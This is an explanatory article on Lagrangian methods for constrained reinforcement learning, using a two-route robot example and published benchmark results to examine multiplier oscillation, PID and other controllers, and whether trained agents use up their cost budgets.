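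The continuity axiom requires that if one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is exactly as good as the second. The one-in-four mixture is better than always taking the slow route, which is better than always taking the fast one. But the one-in-four mixture already uses the whole budget, so mixing in any more fast trips exceeds the budget and makes the result worse than always taking the slow route. No mixture of the one-in-four option and the fast route is therefore exactly as good as the slow route, which violates the axiom.

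Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is too narrow for problems with constraints, while Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems do not always fit their definition of a goal. The theorems are consistent with both views, because the disagreement is about whether a limit on an average is sensible to want. The reversal in the independence example does show that such limits behave oddly, because whether one more bump is acceptable depends on how many bumps the robot has on its other trips.

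### Charging only for the excess

A fixed penalty can work if it applies only to cost above the limit. Suppose the robot's objective is its average reward minus w times the amount by which its average cost exceeds the limit of 1. With w = 2, each extra unit of cost raises the objective by 1 up to the limit and lowers it by 1 beyond, so the best policy stops at exactly 1. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves that, for randomised policies, exceeding a limit can improve performance by at most λ* times the excess. With any weight above λ*, a policy that exceeds the limit therefore scores lower than the best policy within it. The designer doesn't need to know λ* exactly, because the paper also shows that it is at most the possible range of performance divided by the margin by which some known policy stays under the limit.

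This penalty is flat below d, as a side condition should be, but it isn't an ordinary reward. Whether a bump incurs the penalty depends on the average cost over all trips, so no fixed penalty per bump can reproduce it. Adding accumulated cost to the agent's state makes it possible to penalize the agent for exceeding a limit within an episode. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) shows that if such a penalty is large enough, every optimal policy also complies with the limit on expected cost. Complying this way may reduce reward, though. If the robot receives a heavy penalty on any trip with a cost above 1, it always takes the slow route.

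### When a price does work

Ramirez and colleagues prove that a fixed price equal to the multiplier recovers the constrained solution when the problem is convex, and recovers it uniquely when the objective is strictly convex. For the robot, strict convexity means that each extra unit of cost adds less reward than the one before. Suppose the robot chooses its speed, and a speed with an average cost of k earns a reward of 6 + 2√k. Under a budget of 1, it earns 8, and λ* = 1. If a price of 1 replaces the budget, the robot maximises 6 + 2√k − k, which also gives a cost of 1.

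A suitable fixed price can be hard to find. Ramirez and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 400 data points and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 penalty coefficients from 0 to 100. A coefficient of 1 left the average at 54 per cent, and the next, 2.15, raised it to 75 per cent but cut accuracy to 74 per cent. A Lagrangian method, which adjusts its multiplier during training, met the target with 84 per cent accuracy at 15 of the 20 step sizes tried, and the multiplier ended near 1.83. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed coefficient that worked, so the experiment is evidence that such coefficients are hard to tune, not that none exists.

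In a second experiment, their search for a penalty that would leave about half of a neural network's weights active took seven full training runs. Training accuracy was at least 99.96 per cent in all seven, including one that kept only a quarter of the weights, so the results hardly support their claim that overshooting such a target hurts performance. The main drawback was the repeated training.

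### Cost as a second reward

A fixed price on cost changes what the agent is optimising, even if it produces the right behaviour. In the expression J_R − λJ_C, cost is treated the same way as reward, apart from its sign and its weight λ. The designer could count each avoided bump as a parcel worth λ, and the same policies would be optimal. Every bump carries the same penalty, so there is no point at which avoiding more bumps stops improving the objective.

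In the speed example, the robot's cost is 1 under either the budget of 1 or the price of 1, so an observer couldn't tell which was in use. If parcels then double in value and the robot trains again, its cost stays at 1 under the budget but rises to 4 under the price, because it now maximises 12 + 4√k − k.

A fixed price can also make an agent more cautious than its budget requires. Suppose the budget is 5, the price is 0.5, and the two-route robot can drive the fast route carefully, for a reward of 9.8 at a cost of 3. Careful driving scores 8.3 and normal driving scores 8, so the robot gives up reward to reduce a cost that was already within the budget. The robot is still trading reward against cost, although this choice looks like minimising cost as an end in itself. If careful driving earned only 9.4, it would score 7.9, and the robot would drive normally.

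Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a stated limit makes developers more accountable, because outsiders can check it and loosening it is a visible decision. With a penalty, a developer can loosen the requirement by lowering a coefficient, which looks like routine tuning. In their example, a language model that is supposed to produce no unsafe responses ends up producing a few in exchange for slightly more helpfulness, although nobody explicitly approved that trade.

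They also accept that a penalty is often the better choice for a soft preference, or where no clear threshold exists. Broken vases may be such a case. If each broken vase does the same damage and the designer knows how many parcels a vase is worth, a penalty at that rate matches the designer's aim more accurately than a limit of 25 would.

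## What does the moving multiplier do to the agent during training?

Changes in the multiplier λ make the agent alternate between exceeding the cost budget to earn reward and avoiding cost more than the budget requires. Average cost over training can match the budget even if no individual policy does.

After each round of training, a Lagrangian method measures the policy's average cost J_C and updates the multiplier:

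λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

The step size η sets how fast λ moves. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the guide to a software library for safe reinforcement learning, gives the rule in this form.

### The two-route robot in training

As before, the fast route earns 10 at a cost of 4, the slow route earns 6 at no cost, and the budget is 1. Suppose η is 0.1, λ starts at 0, and in each round the robot takes the route with the higher shaped reward, choosing the slow route if they tie.

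| Round | λ | Route | Cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | Fast | 4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | Fast | 4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | Fast | 4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | Slow | 0 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.1 | Slow | 0 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 1.0 | Slow | 0 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.9 | Fast | 4 | 1.2 |

From round 5 on, the robot repeats a cycle of three slow rounds and one fast one. The slow rounds have no cost, and the fast round has a cost of 4, which is four times the budget. Over a cycle, the robot averages a reward of 7 and a cost of 1, the same as the best policy under the budget.

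The average comes out right because λ is a running total. Until the rule stops it at zero, λ equals η times the total cost so far in excess of the budget. After 100 rounds, for example, λ is 1.2, so the total excess is 12 and the average cost is 1.12. If λ stays bounded, the average excess per round shrinks towards zero as training goes on. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe the multiplier as a memory of how far the agent has fallen short of its requirements. They add that stopping λ at zero limits how much credit an agent can build up by doing better than required.

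The running total also explains why the robot exceeds its budget in the first four rounds. If λ starts at 0, the robot has to exceed its budget by a total of at least λ*/η, here 10, before λ is high enough to change its behaviour. With η at 0.01 instead of 0.1, it would take the fast route for the first 34 rounds.

### Why the price arrives late

λ rises for as long as cost is above the budget, so it peaks just as cost comes back down to the budget. The pressure to cut cost is therefore strongest when the agent has just complied, and it pushes cost below d. λ then falls until cost has climbed back to d, by which time the price is too low to stop it.

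Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised the update rule for the multiplier λ as integral control, in which a controller responds only to accumulated error. In their experiments, λ lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

A short calculation shows the same lag. Suppose the robot adjusts its probability p of taking the fast route gradually instead of switching outright. Its shaped reward rises with p at a rate of 4(1 − λ), so let p change at that rate, and let λ change at the rate α(4p − 1), where α plays the part of the step size. Differentiating the first rate and substituting the second gives

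p″ = −16α(p − ¼).

This is the equation of a frictionless spring centred on the correct mixture of one fast trip in four. The robot passes through that mixture twice in every cycle and never settles there. In Stooke and colleagues' general version, friction comes from the curvature of reward and cost. Here both are linear in p, so there is no friction. If each extra unit of cost added less reward than the one before, the swings would die away.

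Real policies add a further delay because they take time to relearn. In the monitoring problem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, where an agent must divide its time between regions, one multiplier passed the critical value of 1 at about iteration 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about iteration 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, which made the temporary violations larger.

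Updating λ faster would shorten the delay, but convergence proofs have relied on updating it more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that slow updates can allow many rounds of violations before the penalty takes full effect.

### Responding to present and rising cost

Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the running total, which gives the standard controller that engineers call PID, for proportional, integral and derivative:

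λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_C − previous J_C)).

Here I is the running total of excess cost, never allowed below zero, and the three K's set the strength of each term. The proportional term depends on the current excess, so it drops as soon as cost does. In the spring equation it acts as friction, which shrinks the robot's swings around the one-in-four mixture. The term doesn't help a robot that switches entirely from one route to the other. With K_P and K_I both at 0.1, that robot still ends up repeating three slow rounds and one fast one, because no multiplier value makes it choose a mixture.

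In most of the Safety Gym environments tested, cost oscillated or overshot under the ordinary update and settled slowly. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation while returns stayed high over a wide range of step sizes. Raising the step size alone also steadied the cost. But in a button-pressing task with a four-legged robot, a step size a hundred times larger made λ swing between extremes from one round to the next, and the robot's return fell.

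The derivative term raises λ whenever cost is rising, even below the budget. Stooke and colleagues present this as an advantage because it prevented overshoot and slowed the approach to the limit, which gives people monitoring a system more time to step in. It also means that the agent is penalized for cost within the budget.

For the two-route robot with a budget of 5, which no route exceeds, the ordinary update keeps λ at 0 and the robot always takes the fast route. If we add a derivative term with K_D at 0.3 and no proportional term, λ jumps to 1.2 after the first fast round, because cost has risen from 0 to 4, and the robot switches to the slow route. Cost then falls, λ returns to 0, and the robot switches back. It alternates indefinitely and averages a reward of 8 instead of 10, although it was never at risk of exceeding its budget. Stooke and colleagues smooth the derivative in practice,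 and a gradually changing policy would react less sharply, but penalizing rising cost still goes beyond what a side condition requires.

A more recent controller also changes the target. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control, which estimates the combined effect of all unmodelled influences on a system and compensates for it. In training, these influences include noise in the measured cost and drift from changes in the policy. The method also replaces the fixed budget with a temporary one that starts at the agent's current cost and tightens smoothly to d. If the robot's cost starts at a steady 4 and the tightening speed is 0.1 per round, the temporary budget is about 3.2 after 10 rounds and 1.1 after 50. Early in training, the agent's cost can therefore exceed d without raising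 the multiplier, as long as it stays under the temporary budget.

Zhang and colleagues report that, in the best cases, the method cuts the rate of violations by 74 per cent, their size by 89 per cent and average cost by 67 per cent. In their comparison of four learning algorithms on two tasks, the violation rate during training was 4 to 50 per cent lower than with the ordinary update. The smallest gains came on a racing-car task, with two algorithms that reuse old experience. In one test on that task, much of the benefit came from the temporary budget, and removing it raised the violation rate from 33 to 65 per cent.

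The two papers also measure success differently. Stooke and colleagues add up only the cost above the limit, which suits a constraint that is meant to be a side condition. Zhang and colleagues count any reduction in average cost as an improvement, so a controller that kept an agent needlessly far below d would score well on their measure.

It is not settled whether better controllers generally improve results. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that neither the ordinary update nor PID was consistently better, and that the ranking depended on the cost limit.

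*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that use a neural network to give each state its own multiplier. The network can generalize wrongly and penalize safe states near a hazard, which makes the oscillation worse. The paper's remedy includes a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect at once, before λ has adjusted.

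### When λ is zero

When the multiplier λ is 0, the policy trains on reward alone, and nothing discourages unnecessary cost. This is the intended effect of a slack budget, but the moving multiplier can produce a misleading pattern.

Suppose the budget is 5 and the robot can again take the route that earns 10 at a cost of 9, which ties with the fast route when λ = 0. If ties go to the costlier route, the robot takes it once and exceeds the budget by 4, which raises λ to 0.4. The fast route is better whenever λ is positive, so the robot takes it for four rounds while λ falls back to 0. Then the cycle repeats. The average cost is (9 + 4 × 4)/5 = 5, exactly the budget, although the robot could earn the same reward at a cost of 4.

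With a budget of 6, the average rises to about 5.7, so the wasted cost grows with the budget. No policy here uses up the budget for its own sake, although this pattern would normally suggest that. The robot is indifferent to cost when λ = 0 and prefers less of it when λ is positive. The pattern comes entirely from the update rule and the way ties break. If ties went to the lower-cost route, cost would stay at 4 and λ at 0. A test for whether an agent uses up its budget for its own sake should therefore include single policies as well as averages over training.

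### When the budget cannot be met

Suppose the budget is 1 and building work raises the cost of the slow route from 0 to 2. Every route now exceeds the budget. The robot switches to the slow route once λ reaches 2, but its cost is still 1 over the budget, so λ keeps rising by 0.1 a round indefinitely.

As it rises, reward matters less and less. Stooke and colleagues divide the training objective by 1 + λ to keep the policy's steps from becoming too large, and OmniSafe's guide does the same. The policy then follows

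(1 − u) × (gradient of reward) − u × (gradient of cost), with u = λ/(1 + λ).

At λ = 1, reward and cost have equal weight. Cost has 90 per cent of the weight at λ = 9 and 99 per cent at λ = 99. The division changes the size of the training steps but not which policy is best at a given λ. If the robot had a route that earned nothing and cost 1.9, it would prefer that route to the slow one once λ passed 60, giving up all its reward to reduce its cost by 0.1.

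An agent in this state behaves as if it minimised cost for its own sake, but it does so because it can't get its cost down to the limit. Whether long training of this kind could leave a lasting disposition is a separate question, discussed later.

Slater's condition, which requires that some policy stay strictly under the budget, rules this out. In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) use the condition to derive an upper bound on λ*, which is 10 in the original two-route problem.

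Designers can also cap λ directly. OmniSafe allows a cap but sets none by default. A cap below λ* prevents λ from enforcing the budget. If λ could never exceed 0.8, the two-route robot would always take the fast route at a cost of 4, however long training lasted.

A lower cap limits the damage from an impossible budget, because λ needs time to come down again, a problem control engineers call windup. If the slow route became free of cost again when λ was 99, λ would fall by only 0.1 a round, and the robot would avoid all cost for about 980 rounds before using any of its budget. With a cap of 10, the delay would be about 90 rounds.

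That works only if the cap applies to the running total. In OmniSafe's ordinary update it does, since the multiplier and the running total are the same number. In OmniSafe's PID controller, one setting caps the final penalty but lets the running total behind it keep growing, so the agent may still be overly cautious for a long time.

A high starting value has the same effect on a smaller scale. OmniSafe's guide warns that the agent may earn little reward if the initial λ or its learning rate is too large, and may violate the constraint if they are too small.

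### Alternating on purpose

Some methods deliberately separate the two phases. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (Ma, Ji and Gao, 2024) starts with a looser budget than the intended one and alternates between two stages. In the first, the agent maximises reward within the current budget. In the second, it minimises cost without letting reward fall below the level it has just reached, and the resulting cost becomes the next budget.

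The second stage removes unnecessary cost without sacrificing reward, at least if the agent solves each problem exactly. The original problem doesn't require this. Suppose the robot starts with a budget of 5 and, in the first stage, happens to choose the route that earns 10 at a cost of 4.8. In the second stage it has to keep the 10 but reduce cost, so it moves to the fast route at a cost of 4.

If the two stages settle on a cost other than the desired one, a third step adjusts the budget. If the robot's budget were 4, the desired budget were 1, and the step corrected half the difference, the new budget would be 2.5. The algorithm then looks for the policy closest to the current one that meets the new budget, and resumes alternating between the two stages. If the cost is far below the desired budget, the algorithm loosens the current budget instead.

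This last rule treats d partly as a target. The published procedure finishes only when the current budget has converged to the desired one, and Ma and colleagues rate a solution higher the closer its cost is to the budget. That is reasonable for a binding budget but not for a slack one. With a desired budget of 5, the robot's cost should stay at 4, but the procedure would keep loosening the budget and the second stage would keep bringing the cost back to 4.

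In one of their tasks, where a simple robot moves in a circle, alternation left the agent too cautious. It earned a reward of 27.1 at an average cost of 1.12, far below the budget of 25. Constrained policy optimization, an older method, earned 32.7 at a cost of 12.9. Ma and colleagues suggest that the task was too simple to benefit from the extra exploration. On a simulated four-legged robot with several cost limits, their method met every limit and earned 9 per cent more reward than the same underlying optimiser with fixed budgets.

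### The average policy and the last one

Many guarantees for Lagrangian training apply to a mixture of all the policies it produces. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this is awkward in practice, because deploying the mixture requires storing every intermediate policy and picking one at random, and the constraint holds only on average over that random choice.

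For the two-route robot, a mixture of the four policies in a cycle is exactly the best policy, provided the robot draws one of them at random before every trip. If the designer draws once and installs the result, there is a one-in-four chance that the robot incurs a cost of 4 on every trip and a three-in-four chance that it never uses its budget. Stopping training at an arbitrary round gives the same odds.

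Developers usually deploy the last policy, so researchers have looked for guarantees that apply to it. A common approach, entropy regularisation, removes the ties by adding a small bonus for randomness. If the robot's objective includes 0.4 times the entropy of its choice between routes, a multiplier of about 1.11 makes the one-in-four mixture its single best policy. With the ordinary update on this objective and η still at 0.1, cost falls to 1.15 in the fifth round and 1.03 in the sixth, then settles at 1.

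Many of these methods also shrink λ slightly at each update. This steadies training, but λ then stops changing when cost exceeds the budget by μλ, where μ is the strength of the shrinkage. The designer therefore has to keep μ small or set the budget slightly below the real limit.

In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding and colleagues (2023) proved that the last policy converges for a method of this regularised type and for a second method that anticipates the next update. They left open how to explore an unknown environment, which Tran and colleagues address. In Tran and colleagues' synthetic test, the last policy was stable with regularisation and oscillated more without it.

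These guarantees can require a lot of training. Among the methods of Lu and colleagues that update the policy only once per change in λ, the fastest takes about 11 times as many policy-gradient evaluations to halve the permitted error. In the setting of Tran and colleagues, halving the error takes about 64 times as many episodes, down from about 16,000 times as many in an earlier analysis. The proofs cover policies stored as tables or built from fixed features in a simple formula, not the deep networks used in most experiments.

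Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead keep updating the multiplier λ after training. Their policy takes λ as an input and switches behaviour as λ changes, so the agent meets its requirements over time without settling on one behaviour.

### Where the budget acts

Suppose the two-route robot's budget is 3 instead of 1, with everything else the same as in the first example. A fast round now raises λ by 0.1 and a slow one lowers it by 0.3. After the initial climb, λ cycles through 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. In each cycle the robot takes the fast route three times and the slow route once, for an average cost of 3.

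At any given λ, both robots make the same choice, and the budget determines only how long λ spends on either side of the value where that choice changes. The training procedure uses the budget d to adjust λ, and the policy responds to the current λ. Someone who examined a single saved policy from either run could not tell whether the budget had been 1 or 3.

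## Do trained control agents use up their budgets?

Trained agents often end up close to their budget, sometimes on tasks where the extra cost brings no measurable increase in reward. Much of this is due to the multiplier λ, which pushes cost up towards the limit when it is below and down when it is above. But some agents trained without that upward push also use up their budgets, and others leave most of their budget unused.

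The evidence comes from comparing agents trained under different limits, and from giving one policy several budgets.

### What the early scores left out

In the 2019 Safety Gym benchmark, Ray and colleagues trained agents on 18 tasks and compared them with an unconstrained agent trained by PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO with a multiplier earned 24 per cent of the unconstrained agent's return and had 2.6 per cent of its constraint violation. TRPO, a related algorithm, earned 33 per cent of the return with a multiplier and had 1.8 per cent of the violation. Constrained policy optimization earned 78 per cent of the return but had 59 per cent of the violation.

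The violation score counts only cost above the limit of 25, so an agent that averages 0 and an agent that averages 25 both score zero. The scores therefore don't show how much of the budget the agents used, only that multipliers roughly enforced the limit and greatly reduced reward.

### Eight tasks at two limits

Spoor and colleagues made the missing comparison on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In four tasks, a simple robot on a flat surface moves in a circle, travels to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding certain areas and objects. In the other four, simulated walkers called Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant earn reward for moving forward fast and incur cost for exceeding a speed threshold.

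For each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, then with three methods at each of two limits. The first method fixed the multiplier at the value estimated for that limit from the earlier runs. The second used the ordinary update, and the third used PID control without its derivative term. They repeated each setting with ten random seeds, for a total of 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each. The table gives average cost and return over the last 5 per cent of training with the ordinary update.

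| Task | Limits | Cost, lower limit | Cost, higher limit | Return, lower limit | Return, higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10, 25 | 9.6 | 19.9 | 42.4 | 41.8 |
| Goal | 10, 25 | 9.1 | 25.5 | 6.6 | 22.8 |
| Button | 10, 25 | 7.8 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 5.6 |
| Push | 10, 25 | 8.9 | 25.4 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| Hopper | 25, 400 | 24.5 | 357.8 | 1,682.5 | 1,682.9 |
| Walker2d | 25, 400 | 22.6 | 381.7 | 3,128 | 3,400 |
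| HalfCheetah | 25, 400 | 22.3 | 315.4 | 2,746 | 2,940 |
| Ant | 25, 400 | 27.8 | 323.5 | 3,387 | 2,727 |

Cost rises with the limit on every task, but the effect on return varies a great deal. On Goal, Button and Push, return was three to twelve times as high under the higher limit, so those agents had a good reason to use it. On Hopper, agents incurred 333 more units of cost and earned the same return. On Ant, they incurred almost 300 more and earned less.

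Under PID control, cost did not always follow the limit. On Goal, it was 27.5 under a limit of 10 and 30.8 under a limit of 25. The controller probably adjusted too slowly. With the settings used, an excess of 17.5 raises the multiplier by only 0.00175 per update. If the multiplier were updated once per training epoch, it would rise from 1 to about 4 over a whole run, while the fixed multiplier for the limit of 10 was 4.67.

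### Why Hopper and Ant gained nothing

Chance explains part of the pattern. Ant's return at the higher limit had a standard deviation of 1,055 across ten runs, which gives the drop of 660 a margin of error of about 750, so the return may not have fallen at all. Hopper's runs were more consistent, and its return probably changed by no more than about 100 points in either direction, or 6 per cent. Of the eight comparisons on walkers with a moving multiplier, only Walker2d under PID control shows a gain clearly larger than the variation between runs, from 3,132 to 4,089.

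The Hopper agent may also have missed reward that its budget allowed. With a fixed multiplier chosen for the limit of 400, it earned 1,980 at a cost of 429, slightly over budget. Mixing this behaviour with that of the ordinary update at limit 25 would earn about 1,927 at a cost of 358, which is about 245 points more than the ordinary update earned at the same cost. The fixed-multiplier runs varied widely, so the size of this shortfall is uncertain.

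The curve of return against cost supports the same conclusion. Spoor and colleagues found that Hopper's return rises steeply up to a cost of about 25, more slowly up to about 300, and then steeply again. The best achievable return is a concave function of the budget, so its slope can't increase again as the budget grows. The curve must therefore show what the algorithm learned, after smoothing, rather than the best achievable return.

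Smoothing matters most on Circle. The fixed multiplier chosen for a limit of 25 gave a cost of 4.75 and a return of 45.2, while PID control gave a cost of 23.4 and a return of 46.1. The cost was 18.6 units higher under PID control, but the return rose by only about 0.9 points, roughly the margin of error. Yet Spoor and colleagues describe the smoothed curve for this task as steep up to a cost of about 20, which is hard to reconcile with a return of 45 at a cost below 5. They attribute small deviations from their curves to smoothing, and explain an anomaly on Button the same way, where a multiplier chosen for a cost of 25 produced 14.1.

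If the 0.9 points are real, the PID agent's cost brought some benefit. Even so, a designer who saw both results would probably prefer the agent with a cost of 4.75.

### The multiplier pulls from both sides

None of this shows that the agents were trying to use up their budgets. In Spoor and colleagues' experiments, the policy never receives the limit as an input. λ falls whenever cost is below the limit, so the penalty on a Hopper that keeps its cost at 25 under a limit of 400 shrinks toward zero, whether or not incurring more cost would increase its reward. The Hopper then trains almost entirely on reward and incurs whatever cost results.

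The procedure would therefore produce a cost near d even if the agent had no interest in d, and complementary slackness also predicts this when the budget is binding. The cost figures in the table can't show whether an agent wanted to use up its budget.

The fixed-multiplier runs give some idea of what happens when feedback doesn't push cost toward the limit. Spoor and colleagues chose each multiplier to produce a cost near the limit, but didn't adjust it during training. With a limit of 25, the four walkers' costs were between 0.5 and 6.3. If agents had a general tendency to use up their budgets, we would expect costs closer to the limit even without feedback.

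Leaving the budget unused sometimes lowered reward, however. Walker2d earned 2,669 at a cost of 3.0 with the fixed multiplier and 3,128 at a cost of 22.6 with the ordinary update, a difference far larger than the variation between runs. The roughly twenty extra steps above the speed threshold could hardly earn 459 points by themselves. More plausibly, the lower penalty let the walker run closer to the threshold the rest of the time, and it occasionally crossed the threshold as a result. Cost of this kind is a by-product of behavior that raises reward, even if the individual violations earn little.

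Results also varied widely between runs with a fixed multiplier. HalfCheetah's average cost at the higher limit was 284, with a standard deviation of 428. Cost can't be negative, so some runs must have stayed low while others went far over the limit. A fixed penalty per unit of cost can produce this split, as in the two-route example. The multiplier here was not exactly a fixed penalty, though, because the training code rescaled the cost gradient to match the reward gradient.

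### One policy with several budgets

A policy that receives its budget as an input allows a more direct test. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained such policies on 22 Safety Gymnasium tasks. Each episode starts with a budget drawn at random between 0 and 30, and the policy's input includes the amount remaining. The training objective penalizes only cost above the budget, so cost within the budget carries no penalty at any value of the multiplier λ. In ordinary Lagrangian training, by contrast, a falling multiplier can reduce the penalty on cost within the budget.

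They then gave each trained policy budgets of 0, 5, 15 and 25 without retraining it, and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes for each of five training runs. The table shows six of the tasks, with return first and average cost in brackets.

| Task | Budget 0 | Budget 5 | Budget 15 | Budget 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,290 (0.9) | 3,285 (5.7) | 3,239 (15.7) | 3,089 (24.8) |
| Walker2d | 3,057 (0.3) | 3,037 (5.2) | 2,975 (15.4) | 2,995 (25.6) |
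| HalfCheetah | 3,027 (0.0) | 3,036 (4.9) | 3,045 (14.9) | 3,054 (25.3) |
| Humanoid | 6,256 (0.0) | 6,334 (0.4) | 6,350 (2.5) | 6,362 (4.5) |
| Circle, simple robot | 50.8 (0.2) | 51.0 (2.3) | 51.2 (7.2) | 51.4 (14.6) |
| Goal, car | 26.2 (1.5) | 30.1 (2.2) | 32.2 (6.4) | 33.3 (11.0) |

The Ant and Walker2d agents come closest to using up the budget for its own sake. Their cost matches the budget almost exactly at every level, but their return does not rise as the budget grows. Moghimi and Ávila Pires watched the policies and saw agents use up the budget early by moving at unsafe speeds, then switch to safe behaviour. They suggest that this switch makes the agents unstable and lowers their return.

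A simpler explanation than a preference for spending is that these tasks reward speed, so a faster step usually earns more immediately. HalfCheetah's return rose by about one point per unit of cost, a total gain of less than 1 per cent over the whole range of budgets. A gain of that size would be undetectable in Ant, whose 95 per cent confidence interval extends more than 100 points either side even at a budget of zero. An agent that takes every small gain would use up the whole budget on such a task with almost no increase in return.

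Discounting may explain why Ant and Walker2d appear to get less reward when they use more of their budget. Training on the walking tasks discounts future reward by 1 per cent a step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for only about 37 per cent of its value, but the reported return counts every step equally. A burst of speed at the start can therefore raise the discounted return even if the resulting instability loses more reward later. If so, the policy still uses its budget to increase reward, but it increases the discounted reward used in training rather than the undiscounted return in the table.

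Early bursts matter for safety even when the total cost stays within budget. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that a long unbroken violation is more harmful than a few brief ones, and that a limit on expected cost treats them alike. In their example, two paths past a forbidden area have similar total costs, but the longest unbroken violation lasts eight steps on one path and three on the other. Their proposed measure divides the length of the longest unbroken violation by the length of the episode, so it would distinguish a walker that uses up its budget in one burst from one that occasionally crosses the threshold.

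Sauté RL, which has no multiplier, gives similar results on the walkers. It tracks the remaining budget and replaces the reward with a large fixed penalty once the budget has run out. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained its PPO version separately at budgets of 5 and 25. Ant's cost was 3.9 at the lower budget and 17.5 at the higher, with returns of 2,704 and 2,711. Hopper's cost rose from 3.3 to 17.9, and its return fell from 1,697 to 1,656. Walker2d's return was much higher at the lower budget, at 3,023 against 2,065, though its runs at the higher budget varied enormously.

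So the multiplier can't fully explain why costs rise with the limit. In both Sauté RL and the policies of Moghimi and Ávila Pires, cost within the budget carries no penalty. On a task that rewards speed at every step, this alone is enough to raise an agent's cost to the limit.

### Limiting the average or the excess

Moghimi and Ávila Pires also trained a version of their agent with a limit on mean cost, as in an ordinary CMDP. They kept everything else the same, including the random budgets during training. The comparison below uses a budget of 25.

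| Task | What the limit covers | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, car | Mean cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36% |
| Goal, car | Excess cost | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9% |
| Push, car | Mean cost | 12.0 | 20.5 | 35% |
| Push, car | Excess cost | 11.3 | 9.4 | 13% |
| Circle, car, harder layout | Mean cost | 18.4 | 83.9 | 60% |
| Circle, car, harder layout | Excess cost | 18.2 | 9.3 | 7% |
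| Button, simple robot, harder layout | Mean cost | 13.5 | 27.5 | 44% |
| Button, simple robot, harder layout | Excess cost | 9.2 | 15.4 | 17% |

On Goal, the agent with a limit on mean cost met the CMDP constraint, averaging just under 25. But it exceeded 25 in more than a third of its episodes, and averaged 46 in those. Limiting the excess cut the mean cost by more than half and reduced the return by 2 per cent. The return fell by 6 per cent on Push and by 32 per cent on the harder Button task, so the additional cost had contributed substantially to the return on Button.

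At least part of the cost incurred on Goal by the flexible agent with a limit on mean cost was waste caused by imperfect training. A plain Lagrangian agent, trained only for a budget of 25 and without the remaining budget in its state, earned more under the same kind of limit (36.7 points) at a lower cost (19.2). The flexible agent's gain of 0.7 points from an extra 13.4 units of cost therefore does not show how much that extra cost was worth. On the harder Circle task, its mean cost was 83.9, more than three times the budget, which is an outright failure to enforce the limit.

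That flexible agent also followed its budget loosely. On Push with the car, budgets of 5, 15 and 25 gave mean costs of 12.3, 18.3 and 20.5, so the same policy exceeded the two smaller budgets and stayed under the largest. An agent that aimed for a cost of d should come closer to it, at least where it can control its cost.

On the walking tasks, limiting the excess had the opposite effect, raising mean cost on four of the six. HalfCheetah's rose from 12.3 to 25.3, while its return stayed at about 3,055. Cost is less predictable on the driving tasks, where the robot meets hazards in random places. It needs a margin to keep unlucky episodes within budget, so its average cost ends up well below the limit. A walker controls its own speed and can bring its cost almost exactly to the limit of 25. A limit on mean cost penalizes each fast step by λ, which discourages fast steps that earn little reward,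 but a limit on the excess doesn't penalize any until the budget runs out.

Penalizing only the cost above the limit is closer to a pure side condition, and on HalfCheetah, agents trained this way incurred more cost for no measurable gain. If designers dislike this result, they are objecting to their own specification, which put no penalty on cost below the limit.

### Budgets that agents leave alone

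Several agents in the same experiments did not use up their budgets. An agent that treated using up its budget as an end in itself should do so wherever it can. The Humanoid agent used only 4.5 of its 25 units, although its task is walking, like the others, and it could presumably have run faster.

The plain Lagrangian agent left even more of its budget unused on HalfCheetah. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained it separately for budgets of 0, 5, 15 and 25, and its mean cost never exceeded 0.1. At a budget of 25 it earned a reward of 3,074, slightly more than the policy that used the whole budget. In Spoor and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary update reached a cost of 22.3 on HalfCheetah under the same limit, with a different underlying learning algorithm. How much of its budget an agent uses evidently depends on how it learns as well as on the task and the limit.

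This unspent budget is not clear evidence of restraint. HalfCheetah can get more reward by running faster, since the fixed-multiplier runs of Spoor and colleagues averaged a reward of 4,089 at a cost of 284. An agent that behaved like that in 9 per cent of its episodes, and safely in the rest, would keep its mean cost close to 25 and average around 90 points more reward. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different algorithms, but it suggests that the Lagrangian agent missed reward that a perfect optimiser would have collected.

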